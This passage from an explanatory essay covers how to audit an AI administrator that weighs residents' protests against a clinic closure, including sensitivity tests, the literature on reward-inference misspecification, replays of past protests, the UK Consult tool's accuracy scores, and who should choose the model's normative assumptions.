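| β = 1.8, silence ignored | 1 resident |
| β = 0.2, silence ignored | 7 residents |
| β = 1.8, silence counted, protesting costs 3 | about 730 |
| β = 1.8, silence counted, protesting is free | 50,001 |
| β = 1.8, silence counted, a push of 3 towards protesting | about 99,300 |
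| β = 0.2, silence ignored, a correlation of 0.2 between residents | none |
| The reason for the protest is not on the model's list | none |

If no number of objections would stop a decision, objection is not evidence in this model, however carefully the administrator counts it. The model also fails if stopping a decision takes 99,300 objections, because that is nearly everyone. It fails in the opposite way if one accidental click on a petition stops any decision.

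Sometimes the model is right to give a protest no weight, for example when a developer has paid the crowd. To check whether the payment is the reason, the auditor can change the file so that the same people turn up unpaid. If the model still gives the protest no weight, the payment was not the reason.

### Step 2: change the assumptions and see whether the decision changes

Next, the auditor varies each assumption over the range someone could reasonably defend. The base case is one protest with β = 1.8, which gives a probability of harm of 0.60 and stops the closure. The campaign rows use the separate model in which a grievance and a campaign can each cause a protest.

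| Assumption | Range | Probability of harm after one protest | Where the decision flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (β) | 0.2 to 10 | 0.23 to above 0.99 | 1.39 |
| Starting probability of harm | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.40 to 0.72 | 0.14 |
| An online form worth +2 or −2 | left out, or included | 0.60 or 0.20 | when the designer includes it |
| Push towards protesting | 0 to 3 | 0.60 to 0.20 | 0.33 |
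| AI judge's bias score | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Share who would believe a false rumour | 0 to 50% | 0.60 to 0.30 | about 10% |
| Share who protest because they enjoy it | 0 to 30% | 0.60 to 0.36 | about 9% |
| Starting probability that a broken promise makes the closure harmful | 0 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Chance that a campaign was present | 0 to 100% | 0.76 to 0.24 | about 18% |
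| Cost of protesting, silence ignored | 0 to 4 | 0.60 to 0.90 | never |
| Other causes of protest, with a 30% chance of a campaign | 5% to 10% | 0.41 to 0.38 | never |

Nine of the eleven assumptions can determine whether the clinic closes. How hard it is to protest barely matters for a single protest, but it determines the outcome once the administrator counts silence as evidence, as it did with the 1,000 protesters and 99,000 silent residents.

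A designer can make any model look stable by choosing narrow ranges for its assumptions, so the auditor should ask where each range came from. If the decision changes within a defensible range, the administrator's answer depends more on the value the designer chose than on the residents' behaviour. The council should then pay for better evidence on that assumption or make the decision itself.

Varying one assumption at a time can also miss a problem. With a push of 0.3 towards protesting, the probability of harm after one protest is 0.51. If instead the model assumes that 5% of residents would believe a false rumour, the probability is 0.55. In either case, the protest still stops the closure. With both allowances, the probability falls to 0.47 and the clinic closes. An auditor should therefore test combinations of small allowances, especially if different teams added them.

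The shape of the noise matters as well as its amount. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that a researcher's assumption about this shape affects the estimate of what people want, and then the prediction of what they would do under a new policy. Suppose three models all predict that a resident picks the better option 86% of the time when the stakes are 1 and protesting has no downside for her. In the first, she errs equally often whatever the stakes. The second is the Boltzmann model. The third adds a random error, drawn from a bell curve, to the value of each option.

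If the burden of protesting is 3, she is better off staying home whether the closure harms or helps her. Her protest then has a likelihood ratio of 1 under the constant-error-rate model, 36 under the Boltzmann model, and about 1,800 under the bell-curve model. The models agree when protesting carries no burden but disagree widely when the burden is large, and an auditor who varies only β would miss this disagreement.

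### How much damage a small error can do

No human model is exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct answer. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

Hong and colleagues' discouraging result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to steer. They prove that, for any assumed model and any set of observed actions, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation and still have a reward function very far from the one inferred using the model. They construct this person by changing her behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. In their example, she becomes a billion times more likely to choose from a tiny range around the observed action, but only if her reward function is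 extreme. They consider such a person unlikely to exist.

The encouraging result needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. If this holds for both the model and the person:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the model and the person

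Divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the person's real ones in the situations she meets. The number c measures how sharply her behaviour responds to her reward function. When the bound applies, halving the divergence halves the largest possible error.

Two-option Boltzmann choice satisfies the assumption if the values stay within a fixed range, but the bound can still be weak. Suppose β is 1.8 and the administrator is estimating a stake between −1 and +1. If protesting carries no penalty, 2/c is about 5. If it carries a penalty of 3, 2/c is about 830, because protest is then so rare that a large change in what residents want hardly changes what they do. The bound therefore allows a squared error about 160 times as large for the same small divergence.

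Hong and colleagues also tested their theory on a simulated lunar lander. Ten people flew it, often crashing because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and used it as the true human policy. As they moved the assumed model in steps from a near-perfect pilot towards this policy, the estimate of where the pilots were trying to land became steadily more accurate. They saw no sign of a small error in the model causing a disastrous error in the estimate. But the only unknown was the landing pad's position, since there was no dispute that the pilots wanted to land on it.

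Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic, concluding in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems lack, and leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limits and warn that anyone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

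Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between two reward functions, because a small distance can reverse a decision and a large one can leave it unchanged. If closing the clinic is worth +0.01 to residents and the administrator estimates −0.01, it makes the wrong decision despite the tiny error. An estimate of +100 when the true value is +1 is a much larger error but still leads to the right decision. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

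### Which errors a model can tolerate

In earlier work, Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition for a harmless error. Let f be the assumed human model and g the way people really behave. Provided that f would give a good enough answer if it were correct, it tolerates g exactly when:

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward function R

Here t is a change to the reward function that preserves everything important, such as the ranking of policies. People may differ from the model as long as they act as the model predicts someone with equivalent wants would act.

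The condition explains the earlier result that a wrong β can be harmless if the administrator is free to adjust the stakes, because doubling or halving the stakes doesn't change which option is better.

If the administrator can adjust the stakes but wrongly assumes a push towards protesting, it subtracts that push from the value that residents' behaviour reveals.

| Imaginary push | Inferred value of protesting if the closure harms (really +1) | Inferred value if it helps (really −1) | Direction |
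|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | right in both cases |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | undecided if the closure harms |
| 3 | −2 | −4 | wrong if the closure harms |

An imaginary push is therefore tolerable as long as it is smaller than the real stake. This limit applies to an administrator with unlimited data, the case Skalse and Abate analyse. In the clinic model, with only one protest and fixed stakes, the largest tolerable push is 0.33.

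In their longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate say that a model free of such errors will never be realistic, except possibly in very narrow domains. An auditor should therefore expect errors and ask which ones would change the direction of the answer.

### Which predictions survive a wrong assumption

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which predictions about a new policy are the same for every set of preferences that fits people's past choices. If the policy adds a known amount to the value of an option, or removes an option, the predicted effect on behaviour is usually the same for all of those sets. If the policy changes how one situation leads to another, the prediction generally depends on which set is correct. These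 results assume that the researcher knows the distribution of the noise and how much people care about the future.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues used American farmland as their test case. An earlier model had set some of the costs of switching land between uses to zero, because little evidence was available. They added data on land prices and rejected that assumption. The old and new models still predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in the returns from crops. But they predicted different responses to higher replanting costs, such as those from a fertiliser tax, and sometimes differed on whether planting would rise or fall.

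An administrator can often predict how a change like removing the online form in the clinic case would affect protest, even without knowing what residents want. Closing the clinic also removes an option, so the administrator may be able to predict where patients will go, though less reliably if missed treatment makes them sicker and so changes the situations they face later. Even a reliable prediction would not show how much the closure harms them, because Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that predicting behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for measuring welfare.

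When an answer does depend on the assumptions, the administrator can report a range. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, shows how to calculate the ends of such a range for a policy's average effect on welfare. If the defensible probabilities of harm run from 0.20 to 0.60, the value to residents of closing the clinic runs from +0.60 to −0.20, compared with 0 for keeping it open.

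One cautious rule is to judge each option by its worst value in the range, which here means keeping the clinic. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) notes that this rule can be conservative and may not produce a recommendation. With ranges as wide as those in the sensitivity table, the rule would block most changes, including good ones. The range is probably more useful for deciding when councillors should take over than for vetoing changes automatically.

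### Step 3: apply the same model to applause

Residents also thank the council in letters, praise plans at public meetings or click a button to support them. The auditor should check whether the administrator uses the same model of error for this approval as for protest.

Suppose the model includes a push of 3 towards protesting but no push towards applauding. One letter of support then has a likelihood ratio of 6.05 in favour of help, while one protest has a ratio of only 1.03 in favour of harm, so it takes 69 protests to cancel one letter of support. If 100 residents object and 10 write in support, the administrator becomes almost certain that the closure helps. With no push on either side, the same letters would make the administrator almost certain that the closure does harm.

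To run the test, the auditor rewrites real objections as statements of support, keeping the tone, effort and type of reason the same. The two versions of each statement should move the odds by the same factor in opposite directions. If they don't, the designer should be able to cite evidence for the difference.

Opposing a plan can be riskier than praising it, and when it is, protest is stronger evidence than praise. People may also praise an official because they want a favour or are afraid not to. A designer who has looked carefully for bias in protest but never in praise has probably built a model that favours whatever the administrator already plans to do.

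### Step 4: replay old protests

The auditor can then run the model on past protests whose claims proved right and on others whose claims proved wrong. A useful model gives the first group more weight. If both groups get about the same weight, the model isn't distinguishing sound objections from unsound ones. If the sound objections get less, something in the model may be penalising them, such as a reliability score that falls each time a resident disagrees.

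The Post Office scandal would make a good test case, because a model that treated the Horizon accounts as facts would give no weight to the branch operators' complaints.

Hindsight can spoil the test. The auditor should give the model only documents that existed before each decision, and should fix its settings before anyone looks at the results. People who know how a case ended should not choose which letters to include, because the letters that proved right will seem more important than they did at the time. If the administrator runs on a language model, its training data may include accounts of a famous case, so lesser-known local cases are safer.

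Selection is a harder problem, because an authority upholds only objections that somebody investigates. Suppose 80 objections came from the town centre and 120 from the outskirts, and half of each group were right. The council investigated 60 from the centre and 12 from the outskirts, without regard to merit, and upheld half of those it investigated.

| Area | Objections | Really right | Investigated | Upheld | Success rate if "not upheld" counts as wrong |
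|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 80 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 37.5% |
| Outskirts | 120 | 60 | 12 | 6 | 5% |

If an auditor counted every complaint the council didn't uphold as wrong, they would conclude that people on the outskirts are very unreliable. The records should separate complaints rejected after an investigation from those never investigated. The auditor should leave the uninvestigated complaints out of the score or investigate a random sample of them now.

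Successful protests create another gap, because nobody found out whether an earlier closure that residents stopped would have harmed them. The test therefore includes too many failed protests, which may have been weaker or come from people with less influence.

Most councils will also have few cases. If the model gives enough weight to 5 out of 10 sound objections, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. A replay this small can reveal a serious fault, but it can't show that the model is good.

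### Step 5: predict the next protest

For the last test, the auditor freezes the model and has it predict who will protest against the council's next decisions, how, and when. Comparing only the predicted and actual totals can hide errors. Suppose the model predicts that 5% of residents will protest in each of two equally large neighbourhoods, but 1% protest in one and 9% in the other. The predicted total is right, but the model has missed something that matters to the second neighbourhood, such as a longer journey.

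Timing can also reveal a fault in the model. A model in which a campaign causes protest predicts little protest before the campaign starts. If most objections arrive in the week before the first leaflet, the campaign can't have caused them.

A model that fails these tests is wrong about how residents behave, which makes its conclusions about what they want suspect, but even a model that passes may be wrong about what they want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a reward function that always fits perfectly, in which the reward for each act is the logarithm of its probability. If 14% of residents protest, protesting gets a reward of ln 0.14, or −1.97, and staying home gets ln 0.86, or −0.15. The Boltzmann formula with β = 1 then reproduces the 14% exactly. These rewards only restate the turnout, so they contain no information about whether the closure harms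 anyone.

Skalse and Abate note that a program that only has to imitate people doesn't need an accurate model of what they want. Forecasting protest is close to imitation, so a council could buy an excellent forecasting system and still not know whether the protesters are right.

To check the inferences about what people want, the auditor needs other evidence, such as interviews, journey times and health records from towns that closed similar clinics. Someone still has to decide which outcomes in that evidence count as harm.

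### What the UK measured when it tested a sorting tool

Software may sort an objection before any administrator weighs it. The British government's Consult tool, part of a set of AI tools named Humphrey, finds themes in public consultation responses and sorts each response under them. Officials still analyse the results and make the decisions, so Consult is not an AI administrator. But if it puts an objection under the wrong theme, the people or systems that use its results may never see the reason behind it.

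Consult had its first live test in February 2025, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*. The Scottish Government used it on a consultation about cosmetic procedures such as fillers, which drew about 2,000 responses. FutureScot's *Scottish Government first in UK to use AI tool* reported that experts checked and refined the themes before Consult sorted the responses, and also reviewed every response by hand. Consult's results matched the human reviewer's most of the time, and the differences had a negligible effect on the overall ranking of themes. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology hopes to save officials 75,000 days of manual analysis a year, according to its *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025).

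The evaluations use the F1 score, which combines the share of the tool's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds, and has a maximum of 1. Consult scored 0.76 on the Scottish consultation, a score the UK government described as widely considered "good". On a later call for views by the Independent Water Commission, it scored 0.79 and 0.82, while human reviewers scored 0.74 against one another, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

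These results are encouraging for common themes, and checking every response by hand made this a careful first test. But neither an overall score nor a ranking of themes shows whether a tool has kept a rare objection. Suppose 20 of 2,000 residents object that the council is breaking its promise to donors, and a tool files all 20 under "general opposition" while sorting everything else correctly. With one theme per response, its F1 score over all responses is 0.99 and the ranking of the main themes stays the same, even though the only objection about a broken promise is missing from the results.

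A separate score for each theme would reveal the error, provided the promise is on the list of themes. If the experts removed it while refining the list, missing it would not lower the score of the tool or of a human reviewer using the same list. An auditor can test for this by planting a few unusual objections and seeing whether officials find them. Officials can also read a random sample of responses without using the themes. Reading about 300 gives them a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of an objection that 1% of people made.

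Think Digital Partners' *Scottish Government debuts AI in public consultations* (2025) quotes officials who said that Consult "takes away the bias and makes it more consistent". Consistency removes differences between individual analysts, but if the tool misreads one kind of objection, it will probably do so every time, whereas a team of analysts might include somebody who understands it. The auditor should therefore compare the tool's accuracy between supporters and opponents, and between fluent and less fluent writers.

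### Who should choose the assumptions

The audit shows which assumptions decide the outcome, but it can't establish which of the normative ones are right. Hong and colleagues note a similar gap in reward learning generally, which doesn't specify whose preferences to learn or how to combine different people's preferences.

Some entries in the model are factual. A survey can estimate how many residents know about the complaints form, and the people who run the survey should set that figure. Other entries are normative, such as whether attachment to a clinic is a want or a bias, and whether a broken promise counts as harm. Technical skill doesn't give a designer special authority to decide these. The department that wants to close the clinic is even less suited to decide them, because it benefits if the model discounts objections.

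Elected councillors are probably the best people to make the normative choices, because residents can question them and vote them out. But a majority may choose assumptions that discount a minority's protests. A panel of residents could review the choices, with places reserved for the people who depend most on public services. Whoever decides should do so before knowing which closure the model will be used to assess, so that they can't work backwards from the decision they want.

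The council should publish each choice in words that residents can use. "β = 1.8" means little to most people, so a better entry would be "We assume that people judge correctly about six times in seven whether a closure would harm them. If we assumed they were right less than four times in five, one objection could not stop this closure." The council should also state who chose the figure, what evidence they had and when they will review it.

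A resident who disputes an entry should be able to have the calculation run again with a different one. If the decision stays the same, the council can show her the result. If it changes, councillors should hear her argument and decide which assumption to use while the clinic is still open. She shouldn't need to understand Bayes' rule to challenge a normative assumption; it is enough to say, "You have treated my attachment to this clinic as a mistake."

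### If people game the published rules

The main argument against publication is that people will exploit what they learn. If a council announces that letters count more than clicks, campaigners will produce letters, which language models have made easy to write. Suppose that after publication 10% of residents write to oppose any closure, whatever its effect on them, and the rest behave as before. The likelihood ratio of one letter falls from 6.05 to 3.8, and the probability of harm after one letter falls from 0.60 to 0.49. A sincere resident can then no longer stop the closure with a single letter.

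The damage is smaller when more people object. Two independent letters would still raise the probability to 0.79. The council can also check that the writers exist and limit each person to one objection. It can publish everything that affects the weight of a genuine objection while keeping the details of its fraud checks secret, as a bank publishes its fees but not how it detects stolen cards.

Secrecy gives professional lobbyists an advantage over ordinary residents, because only the lobbyists can work out hidden rules by trial and error or by hiring former officials. It also lets officials adjust an assumption in the model until it produces the decision they want.

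If residents learn from a published rule that the administrator gives more weight to letters explaining how a closure would affect them, more residents will explain this, and the council will learn more. But the council has to watch for people who claim effects they wouldn't experience. After publishing the rule, it should therefore re-estimate the weight of each kind of protest from new ones, because the old estimates are based on people who didn't know the rule.
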